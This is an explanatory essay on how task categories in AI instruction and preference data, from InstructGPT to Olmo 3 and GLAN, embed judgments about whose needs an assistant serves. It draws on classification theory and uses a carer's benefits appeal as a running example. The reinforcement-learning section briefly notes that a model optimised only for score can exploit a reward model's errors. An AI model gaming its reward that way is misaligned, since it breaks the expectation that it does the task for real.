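# How Task Categories in Training Data Shape What AI Assistants Are For

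## What task categories are and how they reach the model

A large language model is a program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. To turn one into an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, a developer trains it further to answer requests. This training uses example requests, each paired with a good answer or with several answers and a label showing which is better. Early collections held thousands of requests, and current ones often hold millions. No one reads a collection that large in full, so developers sort the requests into types such as "coding", "rewriting" or "safety". They use the list of types, called a category scheme or taxonomy, to plan what to collect, to balance the collection and to tell others what it contains.

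Much of this is bookkeeping, but a developer with no category for some kind of request can't easily notice that the data has very little of it. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) surveys 444 datasets and groups them mainly by the stage at which developers use them: pretraining on raw text, instruction, preference and evaluation. Category schemes appear at every stage, but developers teach an assistant what people will ask of it most directly through instruction and preference data.

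### One request through the training stages

Suppose a woman looks after her father full time, unpaid, and a benefits office has turned down her claim. She pastes the refusal into a chat window, adds notes about what her father needs each day, and asks for an appeal letter.

After pretraining alone, a model has learned only to continue text, so if it is given a refusal letter, it may well write more of the letter. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar response from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. The paper introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and its method is still the easiest way to see how the training after pretraining works.

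The process starts with instruction data, which are example requests paired with good answers. A contractor reads the carer's request and writes the letter a good assistant would write. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model until it tends to produce that kind of letter in response to that kind of request. OpenAI had about 13,000 requests for this step.

Preference data comes next and records which of several answers to a request is better. The model drafts between four and nine appeal letters, and a contractor ranks them. The best might address the reason the office gave, and the worst might invent a diagnosis. Ranking four letters yields six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 requests. To save money, it assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, although its contractors agreed with one another only about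 73% of the time.

Contractors can't rank every answer a model will ever give, so OpenAI trained another model to predict their rankings. This reward model takes a request x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each pair, call the letter the contractor preferred y_w and the other one y_l. Training then pushes down the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The σ term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a contractor would pick y_w. If two letters score one point apart, that chance is 73%; at three points apart it is 95%.

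In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI ran this on about 31,000 requests without human-written answers. It also subtracted a penalty from the score when the assistant moved too far from its fine-tuned version, since a model trained only to raise the score can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

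Recent recipes keep these stages but rely much less on people. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with supervised fine-tuning followed by seven rounds of reinforcement learning. Most of the rounds are named after a capability: reasoning, coding, instruction following, and three kinds of "agent" work, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The team commissioned no new human annotation. Where a program can check an answer's result, it does the scoring by comparing a number or running the code, but no such program exists for an appeal letter.

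### What a category can name

InstructGPT's scheme had ten categories. The shares below are for the requests in its reward model's dataset. OpenAI's researchers made up the examples to resemble real requests.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Turn bullet points into a reply to an email |
| Open QA | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
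| Chat | 8.4% | Talk to a chatbot that answers sarcastically |
| Rewrite | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade pupil |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | An unfinished fragment, "start with where" |
| Closed QA | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story supplied with the question |
| Extract | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

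Contractors applied these labels to requests that OpenAI already had, so the table describes the data rather than a plan for it. The categories are also coarse. Nearly half the requests fall into one that includes stories about bears, Facebook adverts and rap lyrics, and the table doesn't show how many had to do with benefits, illness or a dispute at work.

The carer's letter would count as generation because it is similar to the email reply. If she had pasted in her own draft and asked for improvements, the task would count as rewriting.

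Nearly all of those labels name an operation on text. Other schemes sort by subject, which changes where the letter goes. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of people asking chatbots for advice, uses 25 topics in seven groups. The letter could go under "parenting_family", in the group "Relational & Emotional", or under "legal_civic", in the group "Other & General". The second choice would put a legal dispute with the state in the residual category, which holds whatever the named categories don't fit. Developers also sort pretraining text by subject. The topics for web pages in *Olmix* (2026) include "Crime and Law", "Health" and "Politics", and a page about appealing a benefits decision could fit under all three.

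Current training recipes often categorise tasks by skill. Chang and colleagues divide their instruction data into General Agent, General Chat, STEM, Math, Code and Coding Agent. Writing a letter could really only fall under General Chat. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes three specialised models trained on separate mixtures, called General Task, General Agent and Code Agent. The General Task mixture combines chat and writing with mathematics, science and code generation.

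A scheme can also use occupations as its categories, usually taken from O*NET, the US government's database of paid occupations and their tasks. This woman looks after her father unpaid, so whoever sorts her request has to match it to a paid job with similar tasks, maybe a paralegal's or a social worker's.

Some schemes categorize tasks by risk. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to rank a much more helpful answer above a slightly more truthful or harmless one, unless the task seemed to fall in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. A vivid, useful draft of an appeal letter with a small error can therefore beat a duller but more accurate one if the contractor sees the task as ordinary letter-writing, but lose to it if the contractor sees the task as legal advice.

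Real schemes often mix these principles. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations with chatbots, has seven top-level categories, among them "Writing" and "Practical Guidance". The letter fits both, so someone has to write a rule that decides which one it gets.

### Where the categories act

Task categories can affect a model at five points: when developers plan which requests to collect, set each category's share of the training data, filter that data, decide how to compare or reward answers, and choose the tests that measure progress. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), probably gives the fullest public account of all five.

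Ai2 chose its categories before it collected its data, whereas InstructGPT's table sorted prompts that had already been collected. For the reasoning version of the model, Ai2 gathered prompts under chat and precise instruction following, maths, coding, safety, multilingual, and other, mostly from datasets other groups had already released. A developer working this way looks for data that fits its list. Chat is one of about fifteen entries on NVIDIA's list for one stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which also includes terminal use, office workflows, search, software engineering and safety.

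The 2.27 million instruction examples Ai2 collected for its smaller reasoning model are mostly maths and coding. Maths (which includes a general science set) makes up 42%, coding 30%, chat and precise instruction following 20%, and multilingual and safety data about 4% each. "Other" makes up 0.2%, most of it tasks on tables of data. Logs of real chatbot conversations, from a public collection called WildChat, make up under 4% of the total, and a request like the carer's would most likely be among them, if the data includes one at all. This mix is defensible for a model meant to reason through hard problems. The shares also depend on whether one counts examples or text. In Chang and colleagues' data, General Agent accounts for 40% of the examples but only 14% of the text the model learns from, while maths accounts for 13% of the examples and 29% of the text.

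Filtering can then change the mix again. Ai2 sorted its data with OpenAI's taxonomy for studying how people use ChatGPT, then removed or thinned out WildChat topics it considered irrelevant to the model, such as requests for images and an excess of simple greetings. Its evidence that this helped was informal and came from a set of questions the team had put together by hand to get a feel for the model. Overall, the filters removed far more from some datasets than from others. One batch of WildChat shrank from 74,997 prompts to 36,417, mostly at a step that includes dropping material tagged as unsafe, while a set of verified reasoning problems lost about 0.3%. Some of that gap is surely due to the messiness of real chat logs, though other collections of requests typed by people lost much less. Another batch of WildChat kept about 80% of its prompts, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote,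 kept about 96%.

The category also determines who or what judges an answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes routing samples from each training environment to that environment's own checker or reward model. In Ai2's reinforcement learning, maths answers go to a program that compares them with the correct result, code goes to a set of tests, and instructions with explicit constraints go to functions that check each constraint. Everything filed as chat goes to another language model, which scores it from 0 to 1. If the carer asks for fewer than 400 words, a program can count them, but a language model has to judge whether her letter would persuade an appeals panel.

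Developers may drop requests that their reward model can't score reliably. Chang and colleagues tried three public sets of prompts for their last training stage, which was meant to improve open-ended answers. The set with more diverse tasks gave poor results because the reward model scored it inconsistently, so they trained on a different set. Developers can also build "preference data" without asking anyone which answer they prefer. For its reasoning model, Ai2 took each preferred answer from a large model and each rejected answer from a tiny model of the same family, on the theory that the training needs a clear gap in quality.

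Tests come last in the process but influence the earlier steps. Ai2's main results table for the reasoning model has a safety score and sixteen named tests, including four for maths, three for coding and one, AlpacaEval, for general chat. To choose its data, Ai2 started with 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time, and retrained and tested the model each time. Adding real and volunteer-written conversations raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5 but cut one coding score from 35.4 to 28.7. Nearly every dataset helped on at least one test, so Ai2 kept some of each. A collection of appeal letters would have had to raise one of these same scores to look worth including. *ZGCM-1* (2026) also based its data mixture on evaluations of trial runs. Developers know the tests are imperfect. The Olmo team wrote, half-jokingly, about AlpacaEval: "We're incentivized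 to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it."

### Three claims to test

The conclusion that gaps in a scheme become gaps in the assistant contains three separate claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that category schemes carry value judgments, because whoever draws up the list and sets the shares has, knowingly or not, ranked some people's needs above others'. Testing this claim means looking at the decisions developers made and the reasons they gave.

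Another is that some needs are missing. Showing this requires comparing a dataset or its scheme with some outside measure of what people ask for or have to do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, gives at least a hint of it. When an algorithm grouped the conversations without a fixed list, several of the groups had no counterpart in OpenAI's taxonomy. But that taxonomy is a scheme for describing use, and a gap in it doesn't mean that any training set has the same gap.

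The remaining claim is that missing data makes the assistant answer some requests worse or refuse more of them. Chang and colleagues report that their recipe improves the model most in the areas that get the most training, which is consistent with this claim. Ai2's experiments with preference data support it less clearly. Removing the coding prompts lowered one coding score only from 68.5 to 65.9, while removing the safety prompts lowered it to 51.0. Some of that may be noise, but Ai2 concluded that a prompt's category need not match the area in which the model improves.

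## Why a list of tasks contains a judgment about needs

Scholars were arguing about whether categories carry values long before anyone trained a chatbot. In the best-known work on the question, *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how organisations classify diseases, viruses, nursing work and, in apartheid South Africa, people by race. They concluded that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They didn't think this was bad in itself, since nobody can classify without doing it, but they called it dangerous and worried that people stop noticing categories once everyone uses them.

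In one of their examples, two clerks enter data into the same large database. One considers abortion a crime and leaves it out of the medical records, while the other considers it a routine procedure and includes it. Someone who later counts abortions for a court case gets a figure that mixes the two definitions, and probably has no way of finding out that it does.

Other things fit no category and end up under "other" or "miscellaneous". Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, argued that these residual categories deserve ethical and political study. Everyone makes them, and Bowker and Star found seven on one of their own computers, including "misc." and "fun". They are convenient for the person filing, but anyone who looks at the data later learns only what the items are not. InstructGPT's "Other" class was larger than two of its named categories, and readers can't tell from the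 label what the people who wrote those prompts wanted.

Bowker and Star were especially interested in invisible work, meaning work that an organisation relies on but doesn't record. Their fullest example is nursing.

### The nurses who listed their own work

American hospitals used to keep little record of what nurses did. According to *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, nurses' notes were the first records a hospital destroyed after a patient went home. A standard 1990 textbook on medical records described how some hospitals took the notes out of the file to save space, stored them somewhere less accessible, and destroyed them once the time limit for lawsuits had passed. Accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room, which led one nurse to protest, "I am not a bed!" When nurses stood in for physical therapists at weekends, the payment sometimes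 went to the physical therapy department, and sometimes nobody paid for the treatment. Nurses also contributed to the lack of records, since many resented writing things down while patients were waiting, and few wrote the care plans that accreditation rules required.

A team in Iowa set out to change this by listing everything nurses do. The first version of its Nursing Interventions Classification, or NIC, had 336 interventions in six domains and 26 classes. Each had a name, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. Some, such as "Epidural Analgesia Administration", would be familiar to a hospital accountant. Others, such as "humor" and "mood management", were things nurses had always done but nobody had billed for. The team narrowed a preliminary list through surveys and focus groups with other nurses, then tested it in hospitals. It added more than 50 interventions in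 the years after 1992.

Nurses were describing their own work, and they still left things out. The team kept leech therapy out of the first edition, despite research supporting it, because they feared critics would laugh at it. They added it to the second edition, when they felt their credentials were secure. They left administrative work out of both editions because they most wanted to show that nursing was a hands-on clinical discipline. Several members noticed that the list was strongest in the specialties its developers came from, such as complex physiological care, and weaker in community health and psychological support. After the team rejected one researcher's intervention for lack of evidence, she planned to publish a paper about it and then resubmit it, citing that paper as evidence.

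Other nurses objected to the whole project. In a 1995 open letter, William Cody asked how the team could standardise the language of nursing by adopting the language of "only one paradigm". The team replied that nursing had moved past the grand theories Cody was defending. Nurses at one test hospital compared learning the system to arriving in a new country every day, and said it made them feel like novices again.

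The more serious worry was surveillance. Once administrators can see each task, they can time it, price it and give it to someone paid less. The Iowa team therefore named the interventions but deliberately left the activities under each one loose, to make it harder for accountants to split a nurse's job into pieces. Some of the test hospitals wanted more detail, so that software could turn a diagnosis into a fixed set of activities. The researcher Ina Wagner found that computerised care planning in French and Austrian hospitals could win nurses recognition but also tighten control over them. Where the system attached a time to each activity, she wrote, nurses "learn to assess patients' needs in terms of working time".

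Wagner's findings are evidence that this kind of visibility can bring closer control, but they come from other systems. For NIC itself, Bowker and colleagues described the drawbacks of visibility as "as yet uncertain". Joanne McCloskey, one of the two leaders of the Iowa team, accepted that there might be problems and thought nurses should face them openly, as doctors had long done. Visibility for nurses could also disadvantage other people. If nurses claim a definite set of tasks, the remaining tasks may go to technicians and less qualified nurses, whose work then becomes the new "other".

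If an AI developer's data had a category for dissent, the developer could use it to find requests for help with a strike leaflet and improve the answers. The developer could also use the same category to filter those requests out or to count the people who send them.

The nursing case also shows why gaps in a scheme are hard to prove. An auditor needs records of what the scheme missed, but people mostly record what it has a place for. A developer has the same problem if it sorts its chat logs with a fixed list and then uses the results to check that list.

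### Do shared categories control people or help them cooperate?

A similar dispute in computer science concerned The Coordinator, a program that the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the former Chilean minister Fernando Flores designed for office messages. Before sending a message, a user chose its purpose from a short menu, such as a request or a promise, and entered any dates. The software then tracked who had committed to what.

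In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that the design gave managers too much power and carried "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". The designers believed that office communication was muddled and that people would benefit from having to state their intentions. The program also left a record that someone could later use to hold a colleague to account. Suchman contrasted this with a 1966 lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about teenagers and their cars. Adults called these young people "teenagers", but some of the teenagers called themselves "hotrodders" and decided for themselves who counted as one and how a member should behave.

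Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, paying for things from it and putting customers' money into it. This worked until the business grew, and both he and the tax authorities needed to know what money had come in and what it was for. If every company invented its own bookkeeping, nobody could check one set of accounts against another. Winograd thought that large groups of people who rarely meet need shared categories to do anything together, and that the only real question is how to impose them appropriately.

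AI developers are in much the same position as the growing business. Hundreds of contractors can't write examples for one model unless they have a common way to divide the work. Winograd's argument gives a developer a reason to have a list, but little help in choosing one. He conceded that The Coordinator and its successors had worked far better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that the people in a situation have to help draw up its categories, and that it is dangerous to believe any set of categories captures everything that matters to them.

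In her reply, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) objected to some people deciding which categories are good for others. She did not object to categories as such, which can help people as well as constrain them. She wrote that there was nothing oppressive about a manager's view of an office, but that presenting it as everybody's view made other people's concerns invisible. This claim is narrower than the one her first paper seemed to make, and easier to defend.

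The comparison with AI training data is imperfect. Office workers could see The Coordinator's menu, and field reports describe them using the features they liked and ignoring the rest. Someone asking a chatbot for help can't see or work around the categories behind its training, but she doesn't have to pick one and can type whatever she wants.

### Needs, care and the cost of mistakes

People often disagree about what somebody needs. In her 1989 book *Unruly Practices*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser pointed out that claims about needs have the form "A needs X in order to Y". Almost everyone agrees that homeless people need shelter in order to survive a cold winter, but they agree much less about whether that means a hostel bed or a permanent home, and about what else it would take to provide one. Fraser thought people fight over whether a need is a public matter, who gets to define it, and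 how to meet it. Experts often settle the definition without much debate, by turning a political demand into a case that a professional can process.

A carer who asks a chatbot for help with her benefits appeal needs a letter to win it, an income to keep looking after her father, and quite possibly help with his care. A category called "Writing" covers only the letter. The letter may well be the right thing for a chatbot to help with, but a developer who judges the answer only by how well the letter reads has already accepted one view of what she needs.

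In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto offered an explanation of why some needs get less attention than others. She and Berenice Fisher had defined care broadly, as everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. Tronto divided care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and receiving the care. Powerful people tend to notice needs and take responsibility for them, while women, servants and badly paid workers do most of the hands-on work. People who have others to cook, clean and nurse for them can ignore how much they depend on that work, which Tronto called "privileged irresponsibility".

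If Tronto is right, a team of well-paid engineers will more easily think of "debugging" as a category than "bathing an elderly parent". This is only a prediction, and engineers have parents and children too. A theory of why people overlook care can't establish that any particular dataset includes too little of it.

A different argument, called inductive risk, comes from the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and someone has to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. His example was that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of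 whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, experts looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling the borderline slides cancerous risks overregulation, while calling them harmless risks people's health.

Developers face the same sort of choice when they filter data. Suppose a filter estimates a probability p that a training example is unsafe. Let K be the harm of keeping an unsafe example and R the harm of removing a good one. Removing the example does less expected harm when

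pK > (1 − p)R, or equivalently p > R / (R + K)

A developer who thinks keeping an unsafe example is nine times as bad as losing a good one should remove every example with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. For a developer who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Suppose a carer asks how much of a sedative her confused father can safely take, and the filter estimates a 30% chance that the example is unsafe. The first developer would remove her question and the second would keep it. A better filter would estimate p more accurately, but it couldn't determine what K and R should be.

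The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Even if he is right about science, this doesn't help someone building a dataset, who has to include each example, leave it out or choose how much weight to give it.

### The argument in four steps

The case that a category scheme contains a judgment about needs is short enough to write out:

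1. A developer has limited data, staff time and computing power, so spending more on one kind of request leaves less for the others.
2. The developer uses a category scheme to decide how to spend them.
3. Spending more on one kind of request than on another puts the needs behind it ahead of the needs behind the other.
4. So a developer that adopts a category scheme ranks people's needs.

Premise 1 seems sound. Developers are still short of experts and of reliable ways to score open-ended answers, and improving one ability can make another worse, as Ai2 found when it added conversations to its data. The number of examples limits developers less than it did when InstructGPT was trained, because they can now generate millions with other models.

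Premise 2 is true of schemes that guide data collection, like Ai2's, but not of labels added afterwards, like InstructGPT's, because a label that only describes data doesn't allocate anything until somebody uses it to make a decision.

Premise 3 is wrong as it stands. A developer might spend very little on birthday poems because the model already writes good ones. The better evidence of a developer's priorities is where it puts its next bit of effort. Suppose 1,000 more examples would improve coding answers by two points or appeal letters by six, on some common scale of quality. Let w_code and w_appeal be the importance the developer gives to one point of improvement in each. If it knows these figures and chooses coding, then

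2 × w_code > 6 × w_appeal

so it must think that a point of coding quality is worth more than three times as much as a point of appeal-letter quality. Even a developer that always went for the bigger improvement would be using a weighting, one in which every point counts the same.

The argument works with this repair, but it supports less than its critics or defenders might expect. An outsider can't infer a developer's priorities from a table of training data shares alone, because a small share might mean that the task is unimportant or that the model already does it well enough. The developer may not know which is true either if it has never tested the model on that kind of request.

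### Can a developer just follow demand?

A developer might object that its task list only describes demand and doesn't rank anyone's needs, because the developer sets each task's share of the training data to match what people ask for.

But "what people want" could mean several things. Developers usually use "demand" to mean how often people ask for something. Willingness to pay is the most they would pay for it, which depends partly on how much money they have. A preference is what they would choose if all the options were open to them. Need is harder to define, but the philosopher David Wiggins gave a useful account, on which people need something, roughly, if they will come to harm without it.

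Imagine a small town whose residents send an assistant 1,000 requests a month, of four kinds. All the figures here are invented.

| Request | Number a month | Total people would pay | Residents who most want it done well | Result of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy up a work email | 500 | $500 | 20% | An awkward moment with a colleague |
| Fix a small shop's website | 300 | $6,000 | 10% | A day of lost orders |
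| Plan a holiday | 150 | $900 | 40% | A duller trip |
| Appeal a refused carer's benefit | 50 | $150 | 30% | Months without an income |

Each measure puts a different request at the top:

| Measure | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|
| Demand | Email, website, holiday, appeal |
| Willingness to pay | Website, holiday, email, appeal |
| Preference | Holiday, appeal, email, website |
| Need | Appeal, website, email, holiday |

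The carers would pay only $3 each because they have just lost their income. Many residents who have never had to make an appeal still choose it, perhaps because they think they might have to some day. If the developer commissions 1,000 training examples and divides them in proportion to one of these measures, the appeal gets 50 under demand, 20 under willingness to pay and 300 under preference. To divide them by need, the developer would first have to decide how many days of lost orders are as bad as a month without an income.

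So a developer that copies demand has picked one of these rankings, the one that gives every request equal weight. Someone who sends 100 requests a day counts 100 times as much as someone who sends one, and a carer who has no time to try a chatbot doesn't count at all. Demand also depends on what the assistant can already do. If it wrote bad appeal letters last year, some people will have stopped asking for them, and this year's logs will understate how much people want them.

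Following demand still has a lot in its favor, because it stops developers from deciding what is good for other people, which bothered both Suchman and Fraser. Developers who go by need instead can abuse the idea by doing exactly that, and philosophers don't agree on who should define need. Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of what everyone should be able to do and be, while Amartya Sen would leave such lists to public discussion. A developer can reasonably choose demand for these reasons, but it has to defend that choice, which doesn't follow from the logs alone.

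### If the model generalises, or nobody meant any harm

Another objection is that the categories may not matter much. A model that learns from thousands of emails and essays might write good appeal letters without having seen one. If so, leaving appeals out of the list doesn't harm the carer.

This is a good objection, and it has to be tested empirically. Ablation experiments, which retrain a model without part of its data, can show how far it is true for a given kind of request. If the carer's letter were just as good with or without the data for that kind of request, the small share would be harmless, and a developer that knew this wouldn't be ranking her needs below anyone else's. But developers also rely on categories when they score answers and choose tests. If no test covers appeal letters, a model that generalised well to them might get worse at them in a later round of training without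 anyone noticing.

The last objection is to the word "judgment", since most gaps in a category scheme are probably accidents. The team worked from the datasets it had, or copied an earlier list, and never thought about carers. It seems odd to say that the team judged carers unimportant.

Suchman touched on a similar question when she discussed the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument about the bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over the parkways on Long Island. Winner wrote that the bridges were too low for buses and so kept out people who depended on public transport. Suchman cited the view that this was political whatever Moses or the designers had intended. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed much of the story, noting that the parkways were closed to buses anyway. The reasoning doesn't depend on the example, though, because a low bridge stops buses whether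 or not anyone wanted it to.

That answers a question about effects, but the objection was about judgment. It seems fairer to grant that an oversight isn't a judgment, and to ask what the developer knew and could easily have found out. The Iowa team discussed leech therapy and left it out on purpose, whereas community nursing seems to have been thin because the list's developers mostly worked in other specialties. A community nurse looking for her work in the list would have found the same gap whether or not it was deliberate. But once members of the team had pointed out the gap, leaving it there would have been a decision.

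## Choosing where the categories come from and who draws them up

The Iowa nurses built their list from scratch and spent years testing it, which AI developers rarely do. Most developers start from existing material: datasets that researchers made for other reasons, requests from customers, the ideas of their own staff, a language model's answer to a question, chat logs, or government statistics about jobs. Each starting point gives a different group of people a say in what the assistant is for, though many of them never know they had one.

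### Tasks researchers already had

Long before chatbots, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, built datasets for single tasks, such as telling whether a film review is positive. In 2021 several teams found that they could rewrite these tasks as instructions and train one model on all of them. Google's FLAN used 62 datasets, which its researchers sorted into twelve groups, including translation, summarisation and sentiment. The company Hugging Face organised a collaboration that trained T0 on a similar collection. In 2022 Super-NaturalInstructions gathered more than 1,600 tasks, mostly from people in the field.

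Researchers had chosen each of these tasks because they found it interesting and could score it, not with an assistant in mind. The data was free, came with correct answers and let other groups check the results. But tasks with one right answer, or at least a reference answer that a program could use for comparison, were much more likely to be included.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, another on about a million from T0, and a third on roughly 13,000 requests from OpenAI's own collection. In comparisons with the third model, contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers only 30% of the time and the T0 model's 27%. The test requests came from OpenAI's customers, which favored the model trained on OpenAI's data. Still, the mismatch between the NLP datasets and what customers wanted was large. Classification and question answering,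 which are common in NLP datasets, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Customers, and the contractors who stood in for them

Most of the requests OpenAI used for InstructGPT came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out its models. Because these were real requests, researchers didn't have to guess what people wanted done. OpenAI also capped each customer at about 200 requests, which stopped the heaviest users from dominating the data.

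The customers were not a typical group, though. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group toward the company's networks. About 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI also left out requests from finished products that customers had built on its models. If a customer had been developing an app for carers, the data could have included requests the developer made while testing it, but not the questions carers asked in the finished app.

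OpenAI then removed requests that contained personally identifying details. This was a sensible protection, but the carer's request is mostly personal details: her father's condition, his daily needs, and a letter with a name and probably a claim number on it. Even if she had got off the waitlist, the filter would probably have dropped her request, along with many others about people's own cases.

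At the very start, customers couldn't supply the data at all, because people using GPT-3 seldom wrote instructions. So OpenAI asked its contractors, a team of about 40, to write requests themselves. They wrote three kinds:

- any task they could think of, as long as the tasks were varied
- an instruction with several worked examples
- requests that matched the uses people had described when they applied for access.

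To protect the applicants, another contractor first rewrote their applications as vague descriptions. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 requests in the fine-tuning set, or 89%. Those requests contained fewer separate ideas, because OpenAI made multiple training examples from each instruction that came with several worked examples. Customers supplied 80% of the requests in the later ranking data.

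People who make up tasks can only write down what occurs to them, so it matters who they are. OpenAI picked contractors partly for how well they agreed with its researchers about sensitive text and which answers were better. Among the nineteen who answered an anonymous survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, ahead of Americans, and about nine in ten respondents had a degree. Only three were 45 or older, the age when many people start looking after their parents. Nineteen answers are too few to support firm conclusions, and they don't show which tasks the contractors left out.

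OpenAI's researchers drew up the ten categories, and the contractors then sorted the requests into them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to their contractors' preferences, to their own preferences "as the researchers designing this study", and indirectly to what their customers valued. They didn't claim that any of these groups were the right people to ask.

### Staff, volunteers and a borrowed list

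In 2023 the software company Databricks wanted instruction data that anyone could use commercially, so it asked its employees, of whom there were more than 5,000, to write some. They produced a dataset of about 15,000 examples, known as Dolly. A company can easily reach its own employees, and they understand what the data is for. But these employees all worked for a company that sells data software, and Databricks warned that the subject matter might reflect that.

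Databricks gave its staff seven task categories from InstructGPT's list and added one for free-form writing.

Later that year, Hugging Face released No Robots, a set of 10,000 examples written by paid annotators. It copied InstructGPT's categories and the share of examples in each, from 45.6% for generation down to 1.9% for extraction. The biggest change was replacing "Other" with coding, at the same 3.5%.

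Hugging Face had decent reasons to copy the list. It wanted an open version of a dataset that OpenAI had never released, and a shared list makes datasets easier to compare, which was Winograd's argument for shared categories. But OpenAI had published those percentages to describe what its early customers happened to type. No Robots used them as a plan for what to collect, and the people following the plan didn't need to ask whether the mix suited anyone else.

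OpenAssistant, the volunteer project whose conversations Ai2 later used, had no fixed list of this kind. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages, and they could choose their own subjects. This removed one kind of gatekeeping, but it left the mix of subjects to whoever volunteered. Of the contributors, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A group made up mostly of young men is unlikely to ask about subjects such as childcare or strikes in the same proportions as everyone else.

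### Asking a model for the list

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, tried to avoid the limits of any one group's requests by having a language model write the whole scheme. They worked at Microsoft and several universities, and they called their method GLAN. Their worry about earlier work was that a model shown a few sample tasks tends to produce more tasks like them. They wanted to start from a map of everything people know and can do, and they took the education system as their guide. The method has five steps:

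1. The researchers asked GPT-4, in several different wordings, to list all fields of human knowledge and capabilities, and to break them down into sub-fields and disciplines.
2. Human annotators voted on whether to keep each entry. If they rejected a field, everything under it went too. After the vote, 126 disciplines remained.
3. For each discipline, GPT-4 took the role of an education expert and listed the subjects a student should learn. The researchers repeated this ten times per discipline and got 100 to 200 subjects for each.
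4. GPT-4 wrote a syllabus for every subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and around five key concepts per session.
5. The researchers' software picked one or two sessions and up to five concepts at random, and GPT-4 wrote a homework question about them. GPT-3.5, which was faster, wrote the answer.

This produced 10 million questions with answers. The 126 disciplines fall into eight fields:

| Field | Disciplines | Share of the list |
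|---|---|---|
| Applied science | 53 | 42.1% |
| Humanities | 20 | 15.9% |
| Manufacturing | 16 | 12.7% |
| Services | 15 | 11.9% |
| Social science | 10 | 7.9% |
| Natural science | 5 | 4.0% |
| Formal science | 4 | 3.2% |
| Agriculture | 3 | 2.4% |

These are shares of the list, and the shares of the 10 million training examples could be different. A topic's share of the list depends on how finely someone splits it. Religion gets four disciplines (biblical studies, divinity, religious studies and theology), medicine and health get about thirty, from dermatology to urology, and tobacco and shipbuilding get one each.

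This scheme covers care better than most do. It lists nursing, geriatrics, paediatrics and social work, but not childcare, elder care or running a household. Its coverage of dissent is similar, with entries for law, journalism and political science but none for protest or union organising. The data may still cover subjects that aren't listed, since the nursing syllabuses may well include care at home and the education syllabuses may include early childhood.

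The homework format is probably the bigger problem. A question written for a student nurse might ask for the stages of a pressure sore. A daughter at home is more likely to ask whether the red patch on her father's heel can wait until Monday, and to mention that he gets angry when she tries to look at it. Both are about nursing, but only the first looks like homework. Li, Dong and colleagues noted that their data was mostly single questions and answers, and planned to add longer conversations.

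It's also hard to say who made the choices. GPT-4 proposed the entries, using patterns in text that an enormous number of people wrote for other purposes. The result looks a lot like a list of university subjects and industries. Annotators, whom the paper doesn't describe, then voted entries out. The researchers pointed out that people could also add disciplines by hand, but somebody has to notice that one is missing, and the voters see only the proposed entries. An advantage of GLAN is that a gap is easy to fix once somebody has found it, since a developer can add "elder care" to the list and generate data for it without redoing the rest.

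### Reading the categories out of chat logs

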